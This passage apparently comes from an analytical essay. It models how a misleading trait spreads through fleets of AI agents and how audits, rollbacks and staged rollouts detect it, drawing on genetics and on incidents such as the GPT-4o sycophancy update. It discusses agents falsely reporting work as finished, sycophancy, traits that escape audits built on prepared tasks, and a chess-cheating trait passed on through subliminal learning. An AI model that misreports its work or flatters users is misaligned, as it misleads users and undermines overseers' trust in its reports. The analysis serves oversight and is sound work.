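*Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance* (Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2019) gives an equivalent formula for plant diseases. In its model, the share of infected plants at first detection follows an exponential distribution whose mean is the disease's growth rate divided by the product of the sampling rate and the test's sensitivity. With the numbers above, the mean is again 2.5%, and there is a 95% chance that detection comes before the share reaches about 7.5%.

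### The same amount of work before detection

To count misleading acts, suppose each agent does 100 tasks per period, carriers mislead someone in 20% of their tasks, and an auditor who sees a misleading act recognises it half the time. This gives the value of q used above, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. When carriers have done the average amount of work before detection, the two cases compare as follows:

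| | Gradual sweep | Wholesale copying |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fleet with the trait | 2.5% | 100% |
| Work done by carriers | Half a period of the whole fleet's work | Half a period of the whole fleet's work |
| Misleading acts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Time since the trait entered the fleet | About 110 periods | Half a period |

Wholesale copying is 40 times worse when measured by the number of carriers and more than 200 times better when measured by calendar time, but the expected number of misleading acts is the same.

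The average amount of work that agents do with the trait before an audit exposes it doesn't depend on how fast the trait spreads. In a fleet of 10,000, a weekly audit selects a given agent with probability 20/10,000 and detects the trait in a selected carrier one time in ten. Each week an agent works with the trait therefore has a 1 in 5,000 chance of exposing it, so exposure takes an average of 5,000 such weeks, added up across agents. The fleet reaches that total in half a week with wholesale copying and in about two years with a slow sweep.

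The speed of spread is also absent from the formula that Liu and colleagues derived for epidemics with no delay between infection and detection. The expected number of cases at detection is the number of positive tests needed to raise the alarm, divided by the chance that any one case is tested. The number needed to raise the alarm matters for a fleet too, because one odd answer looks like noise. An operator who reacts only to the third exposure should expect 300,000 misleading acts instead of 100,000, in both columns of the table.

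The two cases differ if the operator runs all 20 audits at the end of each period. A universal trait can then do harm for at least one full period, and for 1.14 periods on average, while the result for the gradual sweep hardly changes.

Truncation selection can also remove most of the early warning, even when the operator doesn't fill the fleet with copies of a single winner. If the operator keeps the top half of the 10,000 agents each period, 41% of agents carry the trait by the time carriers have done as much work as the whole fleet does in half a period. If the operator keeps only the top fifth, every agent carries it by that point.

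### What a slow response costs

Detection doesn't stop the harm. The operator still has to confirm the problem, decide what to do and change the running agents, and carriers keep working in the meantime. One further period costs about 2.5% of the fleet's work after a gradual sweep and all of it after wholesale copying. Adding the half period before detection gives these totals:

| Response delay, in periods | Total work by carriers, gradual sweep | Total work by carriers, wholesale copying |
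|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 10.5 |

If the response is delayed by four periods, wholesale copying leads to about seven times as many misleading acts as gradual spread, even though the counts were equal at detection. While the trait is still rare and spreading, each period of delay increases the harm by only 5%, the rate at which the trait grows here. After wholesale copying, the trait can't spread any further, but each period of delay adds a full period of work by a fleet in which every agent has it.

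How much an operator should pay for a faster test depends on how the trait spreads. Mastin and colleagues compared two ways of finding the plant disease *Phytophthora ramorum* on British rhododendrons. Inspectors can see symptoms about 14 days after infection, while a test kit works after about 3 days but costs more and misses more infected plants. Because the disease grows by only 0.33% per day, detecting it 11 days earlier helps little, and the same level of protection costs 1.9 times as much with the kit. The kit would become worthwhile at a growth rate of around 6% per day. If every agent in a fleet already carries a trait, detecting it 11 days earlier saves 11 days of the whole fleet's work, which could justify a much more expensive test.

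Deciding whether to reverse a change can cause most of the delay. On 4 March 2026 the AI company Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its coding agent, because some users found the agent too slow. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users soon began to report that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on the default, and the company restored the old one on 7 April. The lower setting wasn't a misleading trait, and Anthropic had announced it, so nobody had to discover that something had changed, but the company still took 34 days to conclude that the change was a mistake and reverse it.

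### Nothing left to compare with

In the audit model, an auditor can recognise a carrier by looking at that agent alone, but some traits are obvious only by comparison. An agent that leaves out its doubts may look normal until someone sees another agent state them on the same task.

Suppose the operator compares ten random pairs of agents each period and, when only one agent in a pair carries the trait, notices the difference with probability 0.1. When a fraction x of agents carries the trait, a random pair differs with probability 2x(1 − x). During a gradual sweep, x rises by sx(1 − x) per period, so summing 2x(1 − x) over the whole sweep gives 2/s, or 40 when s = 0.05. The operator can therefore expect to notice the difference 10 × 0.1 × 40 = 40 times, the first when about 2.5% of agents carry the trait. With wholesale copying, no pair ever differs, so the expected number is zero.

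The only comparison left is between the fleet before the copy and the fleet after it. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on testing new software on a small part of a service first, warns that such comparisons are risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in the measurements. An operator who releases a new version on a Monday, for example, may be comparing a working day with a weekend. The chapter also acknowledges that a full switch may reveal a serious fault sooner, although every user suffers until the operator fixes it.

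An abrupt change can be easy to see. Suppose users complain about 4% of tasks, this figure usually varies by about 0.3 points from day to day, and the trait would add 1 point if every agent had it. Copying the trait to the whole fleet at once raises complaints to 5% overnight, an increase of more than three times the usual variation. A trait that spreads with an advantage of 5% per day never adds more than 0.0125 points in one day, so anyone who compared each day with the last would miss it.

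A misleading trait may produce no complaints, because a user who believes the work is finished has no reason to complain until something breaks, perhaps weeks later. The winning configuration also tends to differ from the old one in many ways. If it finishes more tasks but hides its failures, complaints may decrease on the day the trait becomes universal.

Anthropic faced a milder form of this problem on 16 April 2026, when it released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, and also added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that limited the length of replies. Comparing the service before and after that day would have mixed the effects of the two changes. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop caused by the new line. It removed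 the line on 20 April.

### How partial exposure can hide a fault

A comparison group helps only if someone knows which agents belong to it. In Google's example, a new version handles 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of its requests. The failure rate for the whole service is then 1%, which might look like ordinary noise. Engineers can see the fault clearly when they separate the results by version.

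Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case without this separation. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose, which made the answers worse. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Two other faults, which entered the system on 25 and 26 August, caused different symptoms on different hardware.

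Users had been reporting poor answers since early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the first reports from the usual variation in feedback. Later, many users had problems while others saw normal performance, and the company describes their reports as confusing and contradictory. The routing system sharpened the contrast, because users sent to a wrong server once were likely to be sent there again. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. It began deploying a fix for the routing error on 4 September.

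In the audit model, a fault can last a long time while affecting little of the work. Sonnet 4's fault affected 0.8% of requests for 24 days and no more than 16% for another six. If traffic was steady, that adds up to less than 1.2 days of the model's total traffic. A fault in every request would have done as much damage by the second day, and there would have been no satisfied users to contradict the complaints.

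It's unclear from this case how much of the delay came from partial exposure. Anthropic also blames noisy evaluations, privacy rules that limited what its engineers could read, and Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes, which kept test scores up. The company had deployed changes to small groups first, as Google recommends, but this hadn't exposed the faults. The faults were in the servers and weren't traits that copies inherit from a winning agent. They are relevant here because they clearly show the difference between how long a fault has existed and how much harm it has done.

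### Universal but rarely visible

Fixation describes what the members of a population carry, but carriers may show no sign of it. In genetics, penetrance is the share of people with a given genotype who have the expected symptoms, and expressivity is how severe those symptoms are. In *Incomplete Penetrance and Variable Expressivity* (2022), Kingdom and Wright report that for most single-gene diseases, average penetrance is 60% or lower in studies of the general population. Other genes, the environment and lifestyle can affect penetrance, and even mice with identical genes and surroundings can differ.

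Siamese cats show how the effect of a fixed variant can depend on temperature. *Applications and efficiencies of the first cat 63K DNA array* reports that the variant behind their colouring is fixed in the breed. According to the review *Colour Variants in Siberian Cats*, the variant produces a heat-sensitive form of an enzyme needed for pigment. The enzyme fails at normal body temperature but works in cooler parts of the body, so the ears, face, paws and tail turn dark while the rest stays pale. Newborn kittens are nearly white because the womb kept them evenly warm. Anyone who examined only newborns would not see the dark markings, although every kitten carries the variant.

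Agents with identical configurations also meet different prompts, tools and users, and a trait may appear only with some of them. If the misleading trait appears in 2% of a carrier's tasks instead of 20%, the chance q that an audit exposes a carrier falls to 0.01. Carriers then do as much work before detection as the whole fleet does in five periods, ten times the earlier amount. In the gradual sweep, about 22% of agents carry the trait at detection, instead of 2.5%.

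But the expected number of misleading acts before detection is still 100,000. The operator audits 20 of every million tasks and recognises half of the misleading acts among them, so on average one misleading act in 100,000 leads to detection, whether such acts are common or rare. A rarer trait takes longer to do the same harm, so less harm occurs during a slow response to it.

This result holds only if audits sample real work. If the operator tests agents on prepared tasks and the trait never appears in those tasks, q is zero and more audits make no difference. The opposite bias is also possible. Kingdom and Wright point out that penetrance looks higher in studies of patients and their families than in the general population, because doctors find such families through people who are ill. An operator who learns about a trait from user complaints would similarly overestimate how often it appears.

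A second fault in Claude Code appeared only when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. From 26 March 2026, the software was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning once at that point. A programming error made it keep deleting the reasoning at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. An unrelated change hid the fault in most of the sessions that Anthropic's engineers used to look for it. They took more than a week to confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

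OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless trait that appeared mainly in one context. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI measured the increase at the time but didn't find it alarming. It investigated again after GPT-5.4, when the word had become even more common, and found that two thirds of the mentions were in answers to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of all answers. Nerdy answers therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other answers.

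During training, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality had favoured answers that mentioned creatures, and the habit had spread to answers given without that personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it had the habit too. The investigators had noticed and counted the trait in November, but still needed months to learn where it came from. The trait was also easier to look for than false reports would be, because a computer can search for the word "goblin".

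### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's release of a flattering version of GPT-4o, which the company withdrew within days, is the closest of these cases to wholesale copying of a misleading trait. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It can be misleading in the sense used here because a user may come away believing that a bad plan is good. OpenAI's first, short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

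The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before OpenAI released the new model, its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared tasks, generally looked good. Users in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version while others keep the old one, seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' doubts, and later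 called this the wrong decision.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Watched early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | Began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
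| Friday 2 May | Published the longer account |

OpenAI noticed the trait about two days after it completed the release. That was quick in calendar time but as late as possible by the number of carriers, since the new version had already replaced the old one. Neither account includes an estimate of the number of sycophantic answers. The first account gives ChatGPT's weekly users as 500 million, so even a small share of conversations could have meant a very large number of such answers.

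The episode fits the model best after detection. About two days passed between the end of the release and the first countermeasure, and restoring the old version took until Tuesday. If OpenAI had not changed the instructions on Sunday night, nearly as much exposure would have occurred during the response as during the slow recognition. An abrupt, universal change also seems to have been easy to see, even though OpenAI was comparing weekdays with a weekend.

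The assumption of random audits fits OpenAI's case poorly, because the company relied partly on feedback from users, who choose what to report. OpenAI has so many users that their complaints could produce a clear signal within hours, even if each user were unlikely to complain. A company couldn't count on that if its agents did specialised work for a few clients, or if they misled people in ways that take weeks to discover.

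In the model, detection also happens at first exposure. In this case, people inside the company sensed a problem when almost no users had the update, but they hadn't identified it, and their doubts didn't stop the release. The A/B test had a comparison group of users with the old version, but it still missed the problem because it measured whether users liked the answers, and flattery can raise that measure. Adding users to the same test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

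Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let problems with deception, hallucination or personality block a release, even when the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement. It planned to give more weight to its expert testers' impressions and, when training on user feedback, to users' long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even small updates. In the audit model, a new test raises q only for the trait it measures. OpenAI acknowledged this limit, writing that its evaluations won't catch everything and that real-world use helps to reveal subtler problems.

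## What can be undone after every agent carries the trait

OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, although the flattering version had already replaced it everywhere. No natural population could recover so quickly. In the Wright–Fisher model without mutation, fixation is an absorbing state, meaning one that a process can enter but not leave.

In nature, a lost variant can return through mutation, or with a migrant from a population that still has it. Mutation is usually slow. Suppose one newborn in 100 million regains the lost variant by mutation. In a population of 10,000, this happens about once every 10,000 generations. If the variant is neutral, only 1 in 10,000 of these mutations fixes, so the variant takes about 100 million generations to become universal again. With a 1% advantage, about 2% of them fix, and the wait is still around 500,000 generations.

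An operator who has stored the old configuration can restore it on every agent in one step, which engineers call a rollback. The stored copy reintroduces the lost variant, as a migrant can in a biological population. Lenski's group can do something similar with its bacteria by reviving frozen samples. Fixation in a fleet becomes nearly as permanent as in the Wright–Fisher model only if the operator has lost the old version.

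### What a rollback requires

Once someone has noticed the trait, the operator needs a stored version without it. If each version descends from the one before and no later change has removed the trait, all versions before a certain point are clean and all later ones carry the trait. The operator can find that point by testing the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain the point, and repeating. This takes at most 4 tests for 10 versions and 7 for 100. Each test must include enough tasks to detect a carrier reliably. If carriers mislead someone in 20% of tasks and the checker recognises half of these cases, a carrier passes a 30-task test about 4% of the time and a 44-task test about 1% of the time.

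The stored version also has to be complete. An operator who saved the prompt but rents the model from another company can't restore the old agent if that company has withdrawn the model. Even a complete copy may fail at ordinary tasks if, for example, the business has since changed the format of its customer records. An operator who runs stored versions on current tasks from time to time would find such failures before needing to restore an old agent.

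Finally, users have to accept losing every other change made since the version being restored. If the trait entered with the third winner and the operator notices it after the tenth, going back to the second winner removes eight rounds of improvements. Users who have never caught a false report may notice only that their agent has become worse. The operator could instead repair the current version, for example by adding an instruction to list unfinished work. This keeps the improvements, but the operator has to show that the repair removed the trait and didn't just make it harder to see.

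### The corn blight of 1970

Most of the hybrid corn that American farmers planted in 1970 had the same cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus. A corn plant inherits the genes in its nucleus from both parents, but cytoplasm also contains some genes, and these come only from the mother. They therefore pass to the offspring together, much as an agent's configuration does.

Breeders used this variety, called Texas cytoplasm, because it made hybrid seed easier to produce. To make hybrid seed, they grow two inbred lines side by side and let one pollinate the other. The plants that bear the seed must not pollinate themselves, so workers used to pull off their tassels, the male flowers, by hand. Plants with Texas cytoplasm make no fertile pollen, which made this work unnecessary.

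The same cytoplasm made the plants extremely vulnerable to a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, which had seldom done much economic damage before. Researchers discovered the mutation behind the new race in the Philippines in 1961, and it reached the Corn Belt in 1969 (Bruns, *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, 2017). Bruns puts the damage at 15% of the US crop and $1.0 billion. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) estimates the loss at about 16%, equivalent to $8 billion in current terms. A second fungus that attacked the same type of corn appeared at about the same time (Condon, Elliott and colleagues, *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, 2018).

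The weakness did no harm until the new race arrived, so good harvests in earlier years could not have exposed it. The crop also looked more varied than it was. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* quotes the plant scientist Art Hooker, who wrote in the spring of 1970 that breeders used many different inbred lines but the crop's cytoplasm was "essentially uniform". Seed companies had already produced that year's seed by the time he wrote.

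The epidemic lasted only one year. Seed companies went back to normal cytoplasm and to removing tassels by hand. Breeders still had normal cytoplasm because lines with Texas cytoplasm can't pollinate themselves and had to be maintained with pollen from matching lines that had normal cytoplasm. South Africa also withdrew Texas cytoplasm from its breeding programmes after an outbreak in 1974, and *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens* mentions no later outbreak there.

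New seed did not remove the fungus from the fields. For *Influence of Tillage, Planting Date, Inoculum Survival, and Mixed Populations on Epidemiology*, Sumner and Littrell treated infected debris from the 1970 crop in several ways that November and planted both kinds of corn the following spring. Until the end of May, Texas plants had significantly fewer lesions on plots where they had ploughed the debris under.

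### Records and decisions

A rollback also doesn't undo what the carriers have already done. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, a response delay of one period means that carriers do 1.5 million tasks, of which 300,000 mislead someone. People may have paid bills or released software because of misleading reports. The restored agents may rely on those reports too. An agent that reads a false claim in a project's log that all the tests passed will repeat it in good faith, so a false belief can keep spreading after the trait has gone.

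If the operator searches the records with a program that flags 90% of the misleading reports and 5% of the honest ones, it will flag 270,000 misleading reports and 60,000 honest ones, and miss 30,000 misleading ones. Someone then has to check all 330,000 flagged reports. The search is possible only if each record shows which version of the agent produced it. Some reports are much easier to check than others. The operator can run software again, but may have no way to reconstruct what an agent saw on a web page that has since changed.

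The carriers' output may also become training data for later models. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that deleting the false reports and training on the rest may not be enough to keep the trait out of those models.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, one model (the teacher) passes a trait to another (the student) through training data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their study in April 2026. In the best-known experiment, researchers instruct a teacher to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the answers made up entirely of numbers in the requested format. They train a student on these answers without giving it the instruction, then ask it to name its favourite animal.

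Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 such lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. The result depended on the training method. A student trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) at the lowest possible rank named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained by adjusting all the model's weights. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them, and the rank limits how complex that correction can be.

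Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak at intermediate ranks and traced it to using one learning rate, or step size, for every rank. When they tuned it for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly, so the effect does not depend on LoRA.

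Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer. When they instead chose them by how well the student predicted new lists, as a developer might, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred. Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the student's standing instructions. One student named the wolf in 50% of answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 20% when the instructions called it ChatGPT instead of Qwen. An auditor who tests a student under different instructions could therefore miss an inherited trait.

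### Why a shared base model matters

The effect is much stronger when teacher and student start from the same base model. Feng and colleagues trained two students, one Qwen and one Llama, on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

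A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the two models start with identical weights, and a trait then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each part of the output responds to each weight. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

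Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is never negative. Whatever the prompt is about, imitating the teacher therefore moves the student's weights partly towards the teacher's, unless the trait makes no difference to the output. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. If the two models start from different weights, most of the difference between their outputs has nothing to do with the trait, and the argument fails. It also doesn't fully explain the animal experiments, in which the teacher's preference comes from an instruction and not from a change to its weights.

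A preference for cats is harmless, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transferred more complex traits between models with the same base:

| Trait | Training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number lists | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% with male names |
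| Cheating in a chess game | Number lists | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

Cheating at chess is the closest to a misleading trait, because a player can win that game only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board position. Students trained on number lists from teachers without the cheating trait cheated in at most 7.3% of games. When the researchers tried to pass the letter-counting skill to a model with a different base, that model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

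Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and do not claim that such transfer matters in commercial training. In the chess experiment and the main French experiment, they trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next word or number, which contain more information than the text alone. A student trained only on the text also learned to answer in French, but it did so at most 17% of the time and needed 50 times as many lists.

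An inherited trait may also differ from the original. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. By analogy, a model trained on reports from agents that claim unfinished work is finished might become overconfident in some other way, which a test for false claims of completion would miss.

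The safest policy for an operator is to exclude everything the carriers wrote from training data, including true reports. This matters most when the next model has the same base, as it often does when an operator improves an existing agent. A different base offers less protection when the data are ordinary prose. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher model answers everyday questions, and researchers remove every answer that refers to its preference. The preference still reaches student models from other families, probably through faint traces in the wording. Feng and colleagues found that about 1 in 200 answers from a teacher with a preference for Catholicism contained words such as "grace" or "reverence". In one comparison, students trained on more strictly filtered data named Catholicism about half as often.

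### When every candidate carries the trait

If nobody notices the trait, the operator goes on selecting. Suppose that all 100 candidates in the next round are modified versions of the last winner and have inherited the trait. As in the earlier model, it adds half a standard deviation to a candidate's score. If a fraction p of the candidates carry the trait, it contributes

0.25 × p(1 − p)

to the variance of the scores. This is about 0.06 when half of them carry it and zero when they all do. A bonus that every candidate receives can't affect the ranking, so the scores no longer contain any information about the trait. An operator can't compare carriers with non-carriers either, except in records from earlier rounds.

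If every candidate misreports its work, ranking them by honesty still selects one that does. Suppose eight candidates misreport their work in 18% to 22% of tasks. The ranking picks the one at 18%. If the current version misreports 20%, that candidate also passes the common rule that a new version must be no worse than the current one. An absolute standard, such as a limit of 1%, would reject all eight. To apply it, the operator has to check independently whether the work was done, for instance by running the code.

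A modification might also remove the trait by accident, as a mutation can restore a lost gene variant. If this happens in 1% of candidates, a round with 100 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one without the trait. But such candidates also lack the bonus, so the chance that one wins the round is only about 0.26%, or once in roughly 390 rounds. If the trait had no effect on the score, one would win about once in 100 rounds. When the trait misleads the evaluators, honest candidates look slightly worse in the results, so the operator discards them.

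### Premature convergence

Genetic algorithms have a similar problem, called premature convergence, when one early success fills the population. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues, 2021) studies it with a simple puzzle called TwoMax.

Each attempt is a string of n zeros and ones, and its score is how far its number of ones is from n/2. With n = 100, a string with 60 ones and a string with 40 both score 10. The two best strings, all ones and all zeros, score 50. The program picks a random member of the population, copies it with occasional changes, and then discards the worst member. Corus and colleagues proved that soon after the start, the whole population is almost certain to be heading for the same one of the two best strings. The time needed to find the other one then grows exponentially with n, even if the population is large.

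Once every member is all ones, mutation still occurs, but selection keeps it from changing the population. A copy with a few zeros scores lower, so the program discards it. To survive, a copy would have to change all 100 digits at once, which has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰⁰. In a variant where one of the two peaks is lower, the population ends up on the lower one about half the time.

A fleet with a misleading trait can get stuck in the same way if the first steps towards honesty lower the score. Corus and colleagues proved that larger populations, a traditional remedy for premature convergence, don't help on TwoMax, a test problem with two peaks. Weaker selection does help. Corus and colleagues favour picking a few members at random and copying the worst of them, which gives lower-scoring lines a chance to improve. Restarting also works on TwoMax, because each new run is equally likely to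 reach either peak.

### Candidates from another lineage

Starting again gives the operator a candidate that didn't inherit the trait from the last winner, but the candidate must also be independent of the trait's source. If the trait is in the base model's weights, two agents with different prompts and tools will both have it. Agents with different base models may also share it if both models learned from the same carriers' output. The maize hybrids of 1970 were varied in a similarly misleading way, with many inbred parents but only one common cytoplasm. According to *Cytoplasm affects grain weight and filled-grain ratio in indica rice*, rice has a similar vulnerability, so breeders now want more variety in its cytoplasm.

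A version saved before the trait appeared is often the easiest independent candidate to get. It would probably lose the next round because it lacks both the trait's bonus and the later improvements, so someone has to give the old and new versions the same tasks and compare what each reports with what it did.

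## Copying in stages and keeping several variants

Copying the winner to every agent at once leaves no agents on the old version to compare with the new one. An operator can keep some for a while by installing the winner on 1% of the fleet, then 10%, then 50%, and finally all of it. Engineers call this a staged or gradual rollout.

### How a staged rollout works

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, adopted staged rollouts for most of its internal configuration changes after two worldwide outages in late 2025. The company already released new software gradually, but according to InfoQ (2026), configuration changes used to reach the whole network within seconds.

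Cloudflare's new system bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it progressively, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses the change if something breaks. Cloudflare updates customers of Workers, one of its services, in groups, starting with those on free plans and moving more slowly through the most critical groups. It expects the change behind its November outage would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

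For a fleet of 10,000 agents, a staged rollout could work like this:

1. The operator stores the old configuration.
2. The operator installs the new one on 100 agents, chosen at random, and records which ones they are.
3. These agents work for a set time, say a week, which engineers call a soak period.
4. The operator applies a rule for moving on, often called a gate. If the new version passes, the operator extends it to 1,000 agents. If it fails, the 100 agents get the old version back.
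5. The operator repeats the last two steps with 1,000 agents and then with 5,000 before updating the whole fleet.

Starting with free customers, as Cloudflare does, protects the most important users, but choosing agents at random makes the comparison fairer. If the first 100 agents all had unusually easy jobs, their good results would be weak evidence about the new version.

A faulty version can also pass the gate by luck. Suppose auditors examine 200 tasks from updated agents and find nothing wrong. If each audit had a chance r of exposing a fault, the chance of finding nothing would be about e^(−200r), which drops below 5% once r exceeds 1.5%. Auditors who recognise half of all misleading acts can therefore be fairly confident that the new version misleads people in no more than 3% of tasks. A version that misleads people in 2% of tasks would still pass 13% of the time.

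Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly flag one honest task in 200, a gate that stops at the first flag would block 63% of harmless releases at the first stage. It is better to audit both versions and stop the rollout if auditors flag the new one clearly more often.

### A model that updates part of the population

A staged rollout resembles a population-genetics model that replaces only part of the population at each step. The Wright–Fisher model replaces everyone at once, while the Moran model replaces one individual at a time. *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues, 2024) connects the two with a model that replaces a fixed fraction ρ of the population at each step. The individuals that die are chosen at random, and each newborn draws its parent from the whole population as it was before the step, as in the Wright–Fisher model.

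When a fraction x of the population carries the variant, one step changes x by ρsx(1 − x) on average, with a variance of ρ(2 − ρ)x(1 − x)/N. Putting these two quantities into Kimura's equation gives the fixation probability of a single mutant with a small advantage. The variance also gives the effective population size:

P ≈ 2s/(2 − ρ)  and  Nₑ = N/(2 − ρ)

The term 2 − ρ is the variance in how many offspring an individual has over its lifetime. In the Wright–Fisher model, every individual lives for one step, and luck in the draw of parents gives a variance of about 1. When only some die at each step, lifespans vary too, and individuals that happen to live longer have more chances to reproduce, which adds 1 − ρ to the variance.

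A generation lasts 1/ρ steps, and a favoured mutant that fixes takes about (2/s) ln(2Nₑs) generations. For N = 10,000 and s = 0.01:

| Fraction replaced per step (ρ) | Fixation probability | Effective size | Generations to fixation | Steps to fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Moran) | 1.00% | 5,000 | 921 | 9.2 million |
| 1% | 1.01% | 5,025 | 922 | 92,000 |
| 10% | 1.05% | 5,263 | 931 | 9,300 |
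| 50% | 1.33% | 6,667 | 979 | 1,960 |
| 100% (Wright–Fisher) | 2.00% | 10,000 | 1,060 | 1,060 |

The value in the last row is somewhat lower than the 1,200 generations given earlier for the same mutant because this formula is a rougher approximation. Replacing fewer individuals at a time can at most double the strength of drift per generation. If the fraction replaced varies at random from step to step, the fixation probability still lies between s and 2s.

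None of these results applies to a staged rollout, even one that updates 10% of the fleet at a time. In the model, carriers and non-carriers compete to be the parent of every newborn. With ρ = 10%, a variant with a 1% advantage that has reached a frequency of 1% still dies out about 35% of the time. In a staged rollout, the operator has already chosen the variant that supplies every replacement, and the schedule sets its share of the fleet at 1%, then 10%, then 50%. Drift doesn't act, and repeating the rollout would give the same frequencies. The Eldon–Wakeley model, in which one parent's offspring replace a fraction ψ of the population, also differs from a staged rollout because it picks a new random parent for each event.

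The winner's chance of fixing is therefore its chance of passing every gate. If it passes them all, every agent has the same source, as after wholesale copying, and any harmless habit it has that no gate measures spreads to the whole fleet.

### Where to aim the audits

Suppose that the new version carries a misleading trait, that each stage lasts a week, and that the operator carries out 200 audits per stage. As in the earlier audit model, an audit of a carrier exposes the trait 10% of the time. If the operator picks agents from the whole fleet, only about two of the 200 audits in the first stage examine a carrier, and the chance of at least one exposure is

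1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.1)^200 ≈ 18%

If all 200 audits examine updated agents, the chance is 1 − 0.9^200, and the trait escapes less than once in a billion rollouts. The last column assumes, as before, that each agent does 100 tasks a week and that carriers mislead someone in 20% of them:

| Share of fleet updated | Exposure, audits across the whole fleet | Exposure, audits of updated agents only | Misleading acts in a full week |
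|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | Almost certain | 2,000 |
| 10% | 87% | Almost certain | 20,000 |
| 50% | Over 99.99% | Almost certain | 100,000 |
| 100% | Almost certain | Almost certain | 200,000 |

With audits across the whole fleet, the trait gets through the first two stages undetected 11% of the time.

As with a gradual sweep, staging alone doesn't reduce the average harm before detection. If the operator spreads 200 random audits evenly over each week, carriers commit about 10,000 misleading acts before the first exposure, whether or not the release is staged. But in a staged release the operator knows which agents were updated and can audit only those. It then takes ten audits on average, or a twentieth of a week, to expose the trait, and in that time 100 carriers commit about 100 misleading acts, a hundredth as many as under random audits.

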